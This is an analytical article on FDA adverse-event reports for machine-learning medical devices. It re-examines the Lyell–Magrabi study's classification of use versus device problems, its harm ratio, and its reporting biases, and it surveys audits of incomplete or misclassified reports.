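Where a study draws the line between machine and human problems also affects its results. Seventeen of the reports that the human-factors specialists read mention flipped images. In Magrabi's scheme, a flipped image most naturally counts as wrong output, which is a technical problem. The specialists counted it as a usability flaw because the system had given its user inaccurate information. That difference helps explain how the same collection could yield 4 percent interface problems in one analysis and usability flaws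 in 229 of 436 events in the other. A prescription based on a drug list that the software had corrupted would likewise count as a machine problem in Magrabi's scheme and as a usability problem for the specialists.

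## The study of 266 reports on machine-learning devices

Magrabi's group later applied its classification to machine-learning devices. David Lyell and Farah Magrabi led the study, which covered 266 events from MAUDE, according to Macquarie University's *AI-enabled medical devices raise safety concerns*. The results, published in 2023, showed that use problems made up only 7 percent of the events but were about four times as likely as device problems to involve harm. The counts do give that ratio, but the FDA's reporting rules could produce a similar one even if malfunctions and use errors were equally dangerous.

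### Finding the devices and their reports

Before the study, most of what researchers knew about the safety of machine learning in medicine came from theory and individual cases. In one case, researchers tested a program that uses health records to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It scored 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, but its manufacturer had claimed 0.73 to 0.83. Lyell's group wanted to see the wider range of problems that arise in ordinary use.

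The group first had to find out which devices used machine learning. The FDA did not report this, and the free text of its approval documents was not searchable. The researchers compiled a list from seven journal articles and a database run by the American College of Radiology. Together, these sources had 875 entries, covering 508 different products.

The researchers searched MAUDE for reports submitted between 1 January 2015 and 22 October 2021. They searched by FDA approval number, but few reports included one, so they also searched by manufacturer and device name, keeping only events dated after the device's approval. For consumer products, they searched the MAUDE website by hand because some consumers named only the manufacturer.

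They then checked whether each device in the reports used machine learning. They looked in its approval documents and marketing material for a claim to use artificial intelligence, machine learning or a specific method such as a neural network. They accepted manufacturers' claims because the FDA prohibits misleading advertising. They excluded devices that only supplied data to a separate machine-learning product, including many blood glucose meters. They also excluded five devices with more than 1,000 search results each, one with 11,848, because they could not confirm that any of the five used machine learning.

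This check keeps devices without machine learning out of the sample, but it cannot find a machine-learning device that was missing from the original list. Because it applies to the device rather than the event, a scanner that contains a trained model stays in the sample even if the report is about a broken motor.

The search produced a final set of 266 events involving 25 devices. Manufacturers reported 241 of the events, hospitals and other user facilities reported 11, and voluntary reporters submitted 14. Submitters classified 238 events as malfunctions, 25 as injuries, one as a death and two as other types.

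| Type of device | Devices | Events |
|---|---|---|
| Mammography | 1 | 184 |
| Patient monitors | 2 | 28 |
| Electrocardiogram (ECG) | 4 | 16 |
| Radiotherapy planning | 3 | 13 |
| Ultrasound | 5 | 8 |
| Computed tomography (CT) | 3 | 6 |
| Drug dose calculators | 2 | 5 |
| Four other types | 5 | 6 |

*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* used a different list of devices and found 489 events for 36 of them. The other 95 percent had none. Reading reports by hand is slow, and Wang, Lyell and colleagues have since tested text classifiers that could pick out machine-learning events automatically.

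### What went wrong

The researchers classified each event by where the main problem arose, from the data entering the device to how someone used the device.

| Where the problem arose | Events | Kind of problem |
|---|---|---|
| Data input to the device | 218 | Device |
| Processing inside the device | 28 | Device |
| Output from the device | 1 | Device |
| Operation by the user | 11 | Use |
| Contraindicated use | 7 | Use |

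These figures add up to 265, so the published breakdown is one event short. The missing event is probably a device problem, because the study reports 248 in total and the table lists 247.

Problems with data input caused 218 events, or 82 percent of the total. In 203 of them, the device captured no data at all, mostly because of mechanical or electrical failures. Scanner arms moved without a command, parts broke or overheated, and machines froze or would not start. A mammography unit with no trained model in it could fail in the same ways. Only 15 events involved flawed data, such as images with parts cut off or known lesions that barely showed.

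Of the 28 events that arose inside the device, 25 were algorithm errors, such as wrong heart rates, inaccurate estimates of urine in the bladder, and insulin doses that were higher than expected. These errors did not necessarily come from the trained model. Devices contain many algorithms, only a few of which use machine learning, and the researchers could not tell from the reports which one had failed.

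According to Macquarie University's summary of the study, 11 percent of events related to "device problems including algorithms". That figure covers only the 28 events in which the problem arose inside the device. The study also counts input failures as device problems, which brings the share to 93 percent.

The study also sorted events by their consequences. Two-thirds (175) were hazards that could have caused harm in other circumstances, and 43 involved actual harm. According to the abstract, 9 percent of events disrupted the delivery of care and 3 percent had no consequences, but the body of the paper reverses these percentages. The body is probably right, because it also gives the counts, 8 events that disrupted care and 24 that had no effect. *From model failure to system harm*, a later paper on AI safety in healthcare, repeats the abstract's figures.

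Another discrepancy is more relevant to whether users check a device's output. PSNet's *More than algorithms* (2023), a short summary on the US government's patient safety site, describes the majority of events as near misses. The researchers classified only 11 events that way, meaning that someone noticed the problem and prevented harm, for instance by recognising an overdose of insulin or radiation before anyone gave it. If most of the 266 events had been near misses, users would appear to catch most faults, but a count of 11 does not support that conclusion.

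### Where the ratio of 4.2 comes from

The headline result compares harm in the two groups.

| | Harm | No harm | Total | Share with harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use problems | 10 | 8 | 18 | 56% |
| Device problems | 33 | 215 | 248 | 13% |

The relative risk is the first share divided by the second:

(10 / 18) / (33 / 248) = 0.556 / 0.133 ≈ 4.2

The study gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 2.5 to 7, and the standard method reproduces it. The method works with the logarithm of the ratio, whose standard error is

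√(1/10 − 1/18 + 1/33 − 1/248) ≈ 0.27

Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors and converting back gives a range of 2.5 to 7.0. The 18 use problems contribute more of this uncertainty than the 248 device problems. An exact test on the same table gave a probability below 0.001 that chance alone would produce a difference this large.

The interval accounts only for random variation between independent events, not for mistakes in sorting events into the two groups. Because there were only 10 harmful use problems, classifying a few of them differently would noticeably change the ratio. If another pair of coders had classified five of the 10 as device problems, harm would appear in 5 of 13 use problems and 38 of 253 device problems, and the ratio would fall to 2.6.

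Such disagreement could easily arise. The study does not list the ten events, but about ten of the 43 harms it describes seem to stem mainly from a user's action or mistake. Another is harder to classify, because a clinician moved a biopsy needle by hand after the device had lost its target. Five of the likely use problems involve radiotherapy. In one, a user working on a small laptop screen seems to have moved the treatment target by accidentally clicking a software function. A usability specialist might well blame the software for that error.

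The ratio also depends on what counts as harm. In 23 of the 33 harmful device problems, the harm was extra exposure to X-rays, mostly because staff had to repeat a scan. A repeated mammogram counts the same as a death. Counting these exposures as harm is reasonable, but under a definition that excluded them, only 10 of the 248 device problems would be harmful, and the ratio would rise from 4.2 to about 14.

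Most of the ten harmful events were mistakes in setting up or operating a device, such as wrong calibration or a badly positioned patient, so they don't measure how dangerous it is to trust a machine. Only one clearly involved reliance on a result, when a consumer put off seeking care after a reassuring ECG. In another, the user followed only part of the software's advice, giving the recommended insulin but not the carbohydrate.

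### The effect of one mammography device

One mammography device accounts for 184 of the 266 events, so it could have determined the ratio almost by itself. The study does not break down use and device problems by product, but its descriptions of harm allow a rough check.

Twenty-six of the 43 harms involved the mammography device. One of these, in which incorrectly entered data led to a misplaced biopsy marker, was probably a use problem, and the other 25 were probably device problems. The remaining 24 devices then have 82 events and 17 harms, 9 from use problems and 8 from device problems. If the misplaced marker was the mammography device's only use problem, the figures for the other devices are:

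- harm in 9 of 17 use problems, or 53 percent
- harm in 8 of 65 device problems, or 12 percent

The ratio is 4.3, almost the same as before, so it does not depend on this device. It would be slightly higher if one or two of the harmless use problems also involved mammography.

Without the mammography reports, use problems rise from 7 percent to about a fifth of events, and algorithm errors could make up as much as 30 percent instead of 9 percent. The 93 percent figure for device problems mostly reflects how often one company reported faults in one machine.

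### How the reporting rules could produce the ratio

Comparing harm in the two groups is fair only if harmless events of both kinds are equally likely to reach the database. The reporting rules make that unlikely, because a company does not have to report a user's harmless mistake with a working device but must report many harmless malfunctions. The FDA's *Medical Device Reporting for Manufacturers* (2016) explains which malfunctions companies must report.

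Under this guidance, a company deciding whether to report a malfunction must assume that it will happen again. Once a malfunction has caused a death or serious injury, the company must also report later instances of it, including harmless ones. This duty normally lasts until two years have passed without another death or serious injury, or until the company can show that the risk is remote. One harmful malfunction can therefore lead to many reports of harmless ones, but a harmful use error creates no duty to report similar harmless errors.

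An invented example shows how much difference this can make. Suppose that 10,000 malfunctions and 10,000 use errors occur, and that 1 percent of each cause harm. Reporters send in every harmful event, 7 percent of the harmless malfunctions, and 0.8 percent of the harmless use errors.

| | Malfunctions | Use errors |
|---|---|---|
| Events | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Harmful events, all reported | 100 | 100 |
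| Harmless events | 9,900 | 9,900 |
| Harmless events that reporters send in | 693 | 79 |
| Total reports | 793 | 179 |
| Share of reports with harm | 13% | 56% |

Harm appears in 13 percent of the malfunction reports and 56 percent of the use-error reports, a ratio of 4.4, even though the two kinds of event are assumed to be equally dangerous in this example. A researcher who had only the 972 reports would see much the same pattern as Lyell's group did. Use errors make up 18 percent of the reports in the example, compared with 7 percent in the study, but reducing the number of use errors from 10,000 to 3,200 lowers their share to 7 percent and leaves the ratio at 4.4.

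In general, if a share h of events cause harm, and reporters send in all of these and a share r of the harmless ones, then

share of reports with harm = h / (h + (1 − h) × r)

As r gets smaller, the share of reports with harm rises, although the events themselves are no more dangerous.

The real counts were 10 harmful and 8 harmless use problems, a ratio of 1.25, and 33 harmful and 215 harmless device problems, a ratio of 0.15. The first ratio is about eight times the second. If the two kinds of event were equally dangerous and people reported all harm, they would have to be about eight times as likely to report a harmless malfunction as a harmless use error for uneven reporting to explain the whole difference. That seems plausible because the law often requires reports of harmless malfunctions and exempts harmless use errors. But MAUDE doesn't include unreported events, so the actual factor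 could be 2 or 20.

Some harmful use errors probably go unreported, since a hospital or company may conclude that the device played no part, and this would lower the ratio. If only half of the harmful use errors in the example were reported, harm would appear in 39 percent of the use-error reports, and the ratio would fall to 3.1. Use errors may also actually be more dangerous than malfunctions, which are sometimes obvious enough to stop the procedure before anyone gets hurt. The calculation shows only that the reports cannot establish whether use errors are more dangerous.

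Voluntary reports could in principle fill the gap. The FDA's *Medical Device Reporting (MDR)* page encourages clinicians, patients and caregivers to report use errors, but only 14 of the 266 events were reported voluntarily.

Some harmless use errors do get into MAUDE because manufacturers file them as malfunctions. Babic and colleagues counted 275 reports on the Dario blood glucose monitor, which they listed as an AI device. The company classed 231 of them as malfunctions, but in many of these it blamed the user. In one case, a user got a wrong reading from an expired cartridge of test strips.

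Lyell's group excluded glucose meters because it found no evidence that they used machine learning. That decision is defensible, but it may have affected the result considerably. Adding 57 reports of harmless use problems would lower the share of use problems with harm to 10 in 75, or 13 percent, the same as for device problems. The Dario reports alone might have included that many.

### Similar findings in England and Sweden

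Lyell's group notes that its result agrees with earlier research on health IT. *Clinical safety of England's national programme for IT* classified 92 percent of 1,606 problems as mainly technical. Problems involving human factors led to harm in 25 percent of cases, compared with 8 percent for technical problems.

The English study describes human factors problems as four times as likely to cause harm, but this figure is an odds ratio (3.98), which compares the ratio of harmful to harmless cases in each group. The relative risk is about 3.1 in the English study and 4.2 in the machine-learning reports, where the odds ratio is about 8. The difference is therefore in the same direction in both studies, but larger in the machine-learning reports.

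The FDA's exemption for harmless user errors cannot explain the English result. But people in any reporting system may be more likely to report an error after it has hurt someone, so the English data could have the same kind of bias.

*Assessing the healthcare quality issues for digital incident reporting in Sweden* also found more harm from human factors than from technical ones, though its sample was very small. The harmful incidents at first appeared to have technical causes, and the researchers linked the harm to human errors only after investigating. If staff investigate harmful events more closely than harmless ones, they may find more human mistakes in them for that reason alone. Some of the harmless device problems in MAUDE might also have turned out to be use problems if anyone had examined them as thoroughly.

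### The case for studying the whole system of use

The researchers conclude that safety work should extend beyond algorithms to everything around them, including the equipment that captures the data, the people who operate it and the purposes for which they use it. This conclusion does not depend on the ratio of 4.2, because problems occurred at every stage and most had nothing to do with an algorithm. One event involved trouble importing CT scans from a hospital's radiology system into radiotherapy software, a problem that testing the software alone might never reveal.

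The researchers also criticise how manufacturers explain use problems. Several companies wrote that their device had worked as designed and that the user was at fault, which the researchers think overlooks the device's contribution. In two reports, a maker of radiotherapy software also said that its device had worked as designed, but added that it would consider changes to make similar errors less likely. That response fits the FDA's view that poor design can prompt use errors.

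The researchers acknowledge that their sample favours common devices, memorable events, and events that meet the FDA's threshold for reporting. They also acknowledge being unable to verify the accounts, which came from people with an interest in the device, or to establish the root causes. They do not say that these limits could have produced the difference in harm, which they present as evidence that use problems deserve special attention.

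An FDA letter about software that looks for blockages in the large arteries of the brain illustrates how much the reports can miss. The agency had evidence that healthcare providers might not know what the software was intended for, and it warned them that misuse could lead to misdiagnosis, injury or death. The researchers' list included devices of this type, but they found no reports of any such event.

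## Reports in which someone acted on a device's output

The totals in the 266-report study show little about what people did with device results, but some of the narratives show more. To show misplaced trust in an algorithm, a narrative would have to establish that the result was wrong, that the user's own input did not cause the error, and that the user saw the result and acted on it. It would also help to know whether the user could have checked the result. The narratives that Lyell's group describes usually leave at least one of these points unclear.

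### Home ECGs during heart attacks

Five of the 18 use problems involved people who took an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, with an over-the-counter device. All five were having heart attacks, and the device reported "normal sinus rhythm", meaning the heart was beating in its usual rhythm.

The device checked for arrhythmias (disturbances of the heart's rhythm), and its result may have been correct every time. The rhythm can stay normal during a heart attack, when a blocked artery cuts off blood to part of the heart muscle. The device could not detect heart attacks, and the manufacturer did not claim in the labelling that it could.

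One of the five had a complete blockage of a major heart artery and delayed seeking emergency care because the device had indicated that "nothing was wrong". This person believed the delay had probably caused more damage. Another took a reading two minutes before calling an ambulance, and called despite the normal result. One person delayed, two did not, one may have, and the fifth report is unclear. Macquarie University says "some" delayed, but the study confirms only one.

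The mistake was taking a normal rhythm to mean a healthy heart. The delay resembles an omission error, but the device was not meant to detect heart attacks, and even a perfect arrhythmia detector would have given the same reassuring result.

The study does not name the device. The label of one similar product, AliveCor's *Instructions for Use for KardiaMobile Card (AC-021)*, warns that the product does not check for heart attacks, that a heart attack can occur with any ECG result, and that chest pain is an emergency. These warnings are clear, but they are in a 17-page booklet, and a person with chest pain is more likely to be looking at the result. Lyell's group similarly says that it is hard to keep the distinction in mind while deciding whether to call an ambulance.

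A cardiologist would be much less likely to make this mistake, so the five cases are weak evidence about clinicians. Lyell's group classed all five as contraindicated use, along with two other events. One was a complaint from a consumer who bought an ECG device and then learned that people with pacemakers should not use it. The other involved insulin.

### Users who departed from the software's advice

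Insulin-dosing software uses blood sugar readings and other information to calculate how much insulin a patient needs. In one report, a clinician gave insulin without the recommended carbohydrate, which raises blood sugar, and the patient's blood sugar fell too low.

This is close to the opposite of over-reliance, because following the whole recommendation might have prevented the harm. The published account does not explain why the carbohydrate was omitted. The clinician may have overlooked it, disagreed with the advice, or had a patient who could not eat.

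The study's classification of this case as contraindicated use is open to question. Innolitics reproduces the terms of use for one such program, EndoTool SubQ, which may not be the one in the report. The terms require staff to consider the patient's full condition before deciding on a dose and not to rely on the program alone. Terms like these allow a clinician to depart from the program's advice, although giving only half of a paired recommendation is plainly risky.

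In a radiotherapy report, a user also overrode the planning software, which estimates how much radiation different parts of the body will absorb. The override made the software treat the patient's body as if it were water, and the patient received 10 percent too much radiation.

### Wrong results that came from the user's own input

Most of the other use problems began before the device produced any result, when a user entered wrong data, chose unsuitable settings or positioned the patient badly. The device then calculated its result from the flawed input.

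In one of these events, a patient died after a cardiac ultrasound did not show that the mitral valve, which keeps blood from flowing backwards in the left side of the heart, had begun to leak badly. The examination used Doppler, which detects moving blood from changes in the reflected sound, and the user had created imaging presets instead of using the manufacturer's. Treatment came late, but it is unknown whether the delay affected the outcome.

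Someone presumably took the images as showing no serious leak and so accepted a false negative. The account does not include whether the patient's symptoms or other tests suggested a leak, so we can't tell how reasonable that was. If the equipment let users save presets that could hide a severe leak, the manufacturer may share responsibility with the person who chose them.

The user who accidentally moved the radiotherapy target with a click was working from home during the COVID-19 pandemic. Someone then reviewed and approved the plan without noticing the error, and the first treatment went to the wrong location. The report mentions no ill effects, but the study's definition of harm includes radiation delivered outside the target.

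The software appears to have planned correctly for the target it had. Its output was wrong only because of the click, and the review was meant to catch such mistakes. The reviewer may have trusted the software or the colleague, or may have looked carefully and still missed the change. The coders gave each event only one category and counted this one as a user input error, so the totals leave out the failed review.

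In another radiotherapy report, an incorrectly defined calibration curve led to excessive doses for seven patients. Staff evidently kept giving doses based on the wrong curve. They may have had no reason to doubt the doses, since a wrong calibration can affect every calculation in the same way and leave no normal result for comparison.

### Wrong results in the reports on device problems

The clearest examples of people relying on a wrong result are not among the 18 use problems. A contraceptive app predicted ovulation incorrectly, and a woman using it became pregnant and had an abortion. The researchers classed this as an algorithm error, and therefore a device problem. That fairly describes the cause but leaves out that the harm depended on someone trusting the prediction. In a similar case, a home ECG wrongly indicated atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, and the user had a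 panic attack.

Both people were consumers with little means of checking the result. The reports that may involve clinicians are harder to interpret.

Two of the reports concern spinal surgery in which surgeons used a computer guidance system to place screws in the vertebrae. In one, the reporter blamed use error, possibly because soft tissue had bent the needle's path so that it differed from the one displayed. This report is probably among the 18 use problems, and it comes closest to showing a clinician who followed a wrong output. But the explanation is tentative, and the error may have come from tracking the needle rather than from a trained model. In the other report, a screw broke through the bone although the device was reportedly working within specifications.

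The writer of an anonymous voluntary report alleged that insulin-dosing software treated high blood sugar too aggressively, lowering it twice as fast as at other hospitals. The study gives the rate as more than 200 milligrams per decilitre per hour. According to the writer, patients developed metabolic problems and ECG changes, and some needed a tube placed in the airway (intubation). The writer also mentioned "several unfortunate outcomes including one patient death".

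The writer did not describe a specific patient, and the manufacturer could not confirm the events. If the account is accurate, staff may have followed harmful recommendations repeatedly, but the writer did not say how staff decided on doses or whether they questioned the software. The software may also have worked as intended but been designed to lower blood sugar too quickly. The researchers classed the event as a device problem. The FDA's data list its event type as "other" instead of "death", so a search for deaths by event type would miss it.

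The false negative from the coronary CT software, described earlier, also remains undecided because its report does not describe any effect on the patient's care. The FDA's *De Novo Summary (DEN130045)* lists suspected acute coronary syndrome, which includes heart attacks, among the conditions for which the software's safety and effectiveness were unproven. It also calls for clinicians to weigh the result against symptoms, medical history and other tests. A physician who relied on the result alone would have gone against that advice, but the published account does not show that anyone did.

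### How many clinicians accepted a wrong result

None of the 18 use problems clearly shows a clinician accepting a wrong output from an algorithm. The study describes only about 16 of them, so one or two others could conceivably be examples. The table sorts the main cases by what the person did.

| Case | What the person did | Was the output wrong? | Study's category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five home ECGs | One delayed care, two did not, two unclear | Apparently not | Use problem |
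| Insulin without carbohydrate | Followed part of the advice | No sign that it was | Use problem |
| Moved radiotherapy target | Approved the plan | Yes, after a user's accidental click | Use problem |
| Cardiac ultrasound | Apparently accepted the images | Yes, because of the user's presets | Use problem |
| Bent needle path in spinal surgery | Apparently followed the display | Possibly | Probably a use problem |
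| Contraceptive app | Relied on the prediction | Yes | Device problem |
| Aggressive insulin dosing | Unclear | Disputed | Device problem |
| Coronary CT false negative | Not described | Yes | Device problem |

The ultrasound and the bent needle path are the main undecided cases among the use problems. Among the device problems, the insulin allegation and the coronary false negative are also undecided.

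When an algorithm produces a wrong result, the coding rule tends to place the event under device problems, whatever the clinician did next. A count of zero therefore does not mean that clinicians rarely accept wrong results. An analyst looking for misplaced trust would do better to reread the 25 algorithm errors than the 18 use problems.

### Errors that users caught

In some of the study's 11 near misses, staff noticed that a calculated dose of insulin or radiation was too high before they gave it. They judged the recommendation before acting on it, as directed in labels such as EndoTool's.

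There were probably very few such cases with insulin. The two dose calculators in the study account for only five events, two of which involved harm, so at most three can be near misses. The study does not explain how users spotted the errors. An experienced nurse may recognize a dose ten times too high as absurd, but a radiation dose 10 percent too high may look normal.

Near misses also cannot show how often users catch errors, because people can report only the errors they notice. Suppose software recommends 100 wrong doses. Staff catch 20 and give the other 80, of which 5 cause visible harm and 75 cause none that anyone notices. Even if staff report every error they notice, the database will contain 20 near misses and 5 harmful events, so users will appear to have caught 80 percent of the errors when they caught 20 percent.

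### How manufacturers assign blame

Manufacturers' narratives that blame users differ in how much evidence they offer. In one, the company wrote, "The system and software functioned as designed. This was a use error related event." The first sentence may well be true, but it only means that the product matched its design. The design could still have made the error likely, for example if a small control was easy to click by accident.

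Another company wrote that its device had probably not malfunctioned and had not caused or contributed to the event, which it attributed to user error. The second claim seems to conflict with Part 803, which counts user error among the ways a device can contribute to a death or serious injury. The company seems to have meant only that the device was not defective.

A third narrative reported that internal tests had found no fault and suggested that poor training or improper scanning might explain the inaccurate scans. Such tests can support the claim that the device worked, but they provide no evidence about how someone scanned a particular patient, so blaming the user in such cases is an inference from the absence of a defect.

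According to a report on the Dario glucose monitor quoted by Babic and colleagues, the user realised that the mistake was his own, and the company concluded that there had been "misuse of the device". A user's admission is stronger evidence than a test in the company's laboratory, but the reader still has only the company's version of the conversation.

The wording of a report also affects research, because coders can adopt the reporter's account of the root cause as their category. This may have happened with the five ECG events. The manufacturer attributed them to use errors because the labelling excluded heart attacks, but a different reporter might have blamed the result because frightened people could easily misread it.

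The radiotherapy software company mentioned earlier said it would consider "usability improvements" but did not commit to making any. It did at least treat the user's error as something design can influence. Lyell's group cautions that other manufacturers may have made similar changes without mentioning them in their reports.

### Reports from 2024 to 2026

More recent reports raise the same question of blame. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* describes at least 16 reports that Medtronic's implantable heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. The monitors use a machine-learning algorithm to reduce false alerts. Medtronic told the FDA that "user confusion" had caused some of the incidents.

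The company later told Reuters that it had reviewed all 16 and found only one missed rhythm. It said that some incidents involved problems with how the data appeared on screen, not with the AI, but declined to explain each one in full. The distinction helps engineers decide which part to fix, but it matters less to a clinician who sees no abnormal rhythm on the screen. A confusing display could also be why users were confused.

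None of the 16 reports mentioned an injury. Reuters does not describe any clinician who withheld treatment because the monitor gave no alert, which would have been an omission error.

In a June 2025 report, someone complained that Sonio Detect, software that helps analyse prenatal ultrasound images, labelled fetal structures as the wrong body parts. The report does not mention patient harm, and the software's owner, Samsung Medison, said the report did not indicate a safety issue. The person who filed it recognised that the labels were wrong, so the report describes a user who distrusted the output. Reuters also covers injuries that occurred during surgery with a navigation system and are the subject of lawsuits.

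Reuters does not describe a clinician acting on a wrong output in either the Medtronic or the Sonio case. It also gives no report numbers, which makes the full narratives harder to find.

Such cases may be scarce partly because the most relevant products generate almost no reports. *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices* (Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues, 2025) found that radiological devices make up 76.5 percent of the machine-learning devices that the FDA has authorized. However, it found relatively more adverse events for devices in clinical chemistry, cardiology and neurology, including glucose and heart monitors that patients use without constant medical supervision.

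For *Is post-market surveillance of AI devices working?*, the consultancy Hardian Health searched for reports on stand-alone AI software. It found none for ten product codes, which cover 244 devices, including 83 that flag urgent scans and 32 that help detect or diagnose suspected cancers. Searches by product code can miss reports filed under another code, so the true number may not be zero. Hardian Health thinks it unlikely that the products are unused or never wrong, and concludes that neither manufacturers nor users are reporting the errors.

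A manufacturer can find such errors itself. HeartFlow regularly reviews its results and reports potential false negatives to the FDA, according to Hardian Health. An internal review can show that a result was wrong, but the company still needs the hospital to explain whether a physician relied on it. When software misses a cancer on a scan, the error may not be discovered for years. A radiologist who agrees with the false negative has no reason to report it at the time, and if the cancer appears later, someone has to go back to the old scan and check what the software showed.

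## Audits of what the reports leave blank or misclassify

To judge whether a clinician wrongly trusted an algorithm, a reader must first know that the algorithm was involved in the event. Several research teams have checked whether reports on machine-learning devices include enough information to tell. Most of them start from the FDA's list of authorized devices it calls AI-enabled.

### Whether AI was involved at all

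*Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (Handley, Krevat and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 429 reports on devices that use AI or machine learning. It classified 108 (25.2 percent) as potentially related to the AI and 148 (34.5 percent) as having too little information to decide. The AI apparently played no part in the other 173 (about 40 percent).

The undecidable reports make the true share very uncertain. The AI was involved in at most 25 percent of all the reports if it contributed to none of the undecidable ones, but the share could be as high as 60 percent if it contributed to all of them. Even 25 percent may be too high, because "potentially related" means only that the AI could have contributed.

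President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, called for a patient safety program. The researchers asked whether existing safety reports could provide evidence for that program and concluded that it would need a more comprehensive approach.

Two other counts are much lower than the 25 percent but don't contradict it, because each team counted different things. Reuters found that at least 115 of 1,401 reports, or 8 percent, mention problems with software, algorithms or programming. Lyell's group classed 25 of its 266 events, or 9 percent, as algorithm errors. A search for mentions of software picks up reports of a frozen screen unrelated to a trained model, and it misses reports that describe a wrong reading without naming its source. The count from Lyell's group leaves out events in which an algorithm was not the main problem.

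Handley's test is also easier to meet than a test for misplaced trust. A report that a scan-reading program missed a tumour would clearly involve the AI, but it might not include whether a radiologist had agreed with the program, overruled it or never looked at its result. At most 108 reports could therefore show misplaced trust in an algorithm, unless some of the undecidable ones also involved it, and the number that do show it is probably much smaller.

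### Fields left blank

In the largest audit of the form's individual fields, Babic and colleagues linked 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 to 823 machine-learning devices. They counted a field as missing if it was blank or contained "No information", and compared the results with those from reports on medical devices in general.

| Field | Missing, machine-learning devices | Missing, devices in general |
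|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90.1% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 21.9% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

The figure of 73 percent does not match the counts given with it, which are 509 blank reports and 101 with "No information", or 65 percent of 943. The other 8 points may come from another kind of missing entry that the text does not mention. Either figure is well above 43 percent.

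The missing locations probably have little to do with AI. The location field is in the part of the form that hospitals and importers fill in, but manufacturers file most reports. The field is empty in nine out of ten reports on all devices, so it gives little information about where machine-learning devices fail.

The other gaps could reflect the habits of a few companies. Two products, a laboratory instrument and the Dario blood glucose monitor, account for 594 of the 943 reports. Babic and colleagues do not break down the missing fields by product. If all 275 Dario reports lacked the entry on health professionals, then by the published counts 335 of the remaining 668 reports, or roughly 50 percent, would lack it too. That is not far from the 43 percent for devices in general. These figures do not show that people who report on AI fill in forms more carelessly than others.

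The two fields about the reporter also overlap. Occupation is missing in only 30 percent of reports, so at least a third of the sample gives the reporter's occupation but leaves the health professional field blank. But the reporter may not have been using the device. A risk manager can report what a nurse did, and a husband can report what happened to his wife.

For studies of reliance, the missing dates may be the more serious loss, because manufacturers often change software after it goes on sale. *From model failure to system harm* cites an analysis in which 44.9 percent of FDA-authorized radiology AI devices had received software-version updates. If a report lacks both the date and the version, a reader can't tell whether the clinician was using the current version or an earlier one with a known fault.

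Manufacturers sometimes tried and failed to fill the gaps, and consumers at home have no duty to help them. In one report on the Dario monitor, the company wrote that "the user refused to troubleshoot with Dario's representatives". In another report with large gaps, the company had followed up several times without an answer.

Submitters can also choose a problem code that means they lack information. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, grouped the problem codes for 903 devices into the broad IMDRF categories. They combined MAUDE reports with European field safety notices, in which manufacturers announce corrective action. Of the 77 devices that appeared in at least one source, 18 had problems in the insufficient information category, 38 in the software category, and 31 in the usage category.

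Ren and colleagues counted 31 of 77 devices (40 percent) as having usage problems, while Lyell's group attributed only 7 percent of events to use. The percentages are not directly comparable because Ren and colleagues counted a device once if any report or notice mentioned a usage problem. A device with one such report among 200 therefore counts the same as a device with only such reports. Their figure suggests that usage problems are spread across many devices, but it doesn't show how often they happen.

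### Event types that do not match the narrative

MAUDE's event types are a quick way to sort reports by seriousness. In the sample of 943, submitters classed 857 reports as malfunctions, 84 as injuries and two as deaths. Babic and colleagues compared some of these labels with the narratives and considered several wrong.

Both deaths involved users of the Dario monitor. On 30 November 2018, a woman called the company to report that her husband had died, and it later became clear that the device had nothing to do with his death. The second report, from 6 February 2019, followed a call from another user's husband. That user had many health complications, and nothing indicated that the device was involved. The label "death" is only for cases in which the reporter suspects the device, so both labels appear to be mistakes. If so, the sample contains no death that anyone had linked to a device.

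Reports of deaths can also be labeled as other event types, as with the anonymous insulin allegation described earlier. Each sample has so few deaths that one or two wrong labels can change the total substantially.

Babic and colleagues have a weaker case against the "injury" label for the HeartFlow false negative, which the company traced to an analyst's mistake. They argue that the label was inaccurate because the device did not cause the harm. But under Part 803 it is enough that a device may have contributed, and the patient had received a wrong result from the product, so the label seems defensible whoever made the mistake. The event type is meant to record how bad the outcome was, not whether the software, an analyst or a physician was responsible.

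The finding most relevant to use errors comes from Babic and colleagues, who write that many reports coded as algorithm malfunctions actually described mistakes by technicians or analysts, and that MAUDE has no field that tracks such mistakes. They give examples, including the Dario users who blamed themselves, but no count, so the share of malfunction reports that describe such mistakes could be a tenth or half. They consider reading all the narratives infeasible on a large scale, but reading 943 seems feasible, given that Lyell's group had sorted 266 events by hand and Handley and colleagues had reviewed 429 reports.

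"Technicians and analysts" also includes people such as HeartFlow's analyst, who was probably not a user of the product. Counting such people as users would overstate how often users were at fault.

bioMérieux's mass spectrometry system identifies microbes grown from patient samples by comparing their test results with a library of known profiles. Most of the 319 reports on the system involve misidentified microbes, and many of these errors seem to stem from gaps in the library. Submitters classified 316 of the reports as malfunctions and three as injuries.

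A doctor who chose an antibiotic for the wrong microbe would be making a commission error, which would be serious if the drug did not work against the real infection. Babic and colleagues could not tell from the data how severe these events were or whether the device caused them. So it is unknown whether anyone acted on the largest group of wrong results in any of these samples. Laboratory staff may have caught some errors by repeating the test, and others may have reached the patient's chart.

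A much smaller group of reports raises the same difficulty with omission errors. The WAVE Clinical Platform lets hospital staff monitor patients' heart signals and alarms remotely. Its only two reports in the sample describe emergency alerts that did not reach the intended recipients. Neither patient had a severe outcome, though a clinician relying on the alert would have had no reason to go to the bedside. These two reports deserve more attention than dozens about misused test strips, but a ranking by number of reports would put the product near the bottom.

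### How far a few products dominate

According to Babic and colleagues, fewer than five devices account for more than 98 percent of the reports on machine-learning devices, compared with about 85 percent for other devices. Their table of product codes does not support this.

| Product code | Product | Reports | Running share of 943 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEX | Mass spectrometry system | 319 | 34% |
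| NBW | Dario glucose monitor | 275 | 63% |
| PJA | HeartFlow coronary analysis | 101 | 74% |
| GKZ | Not described in the text | 81 | 82% |
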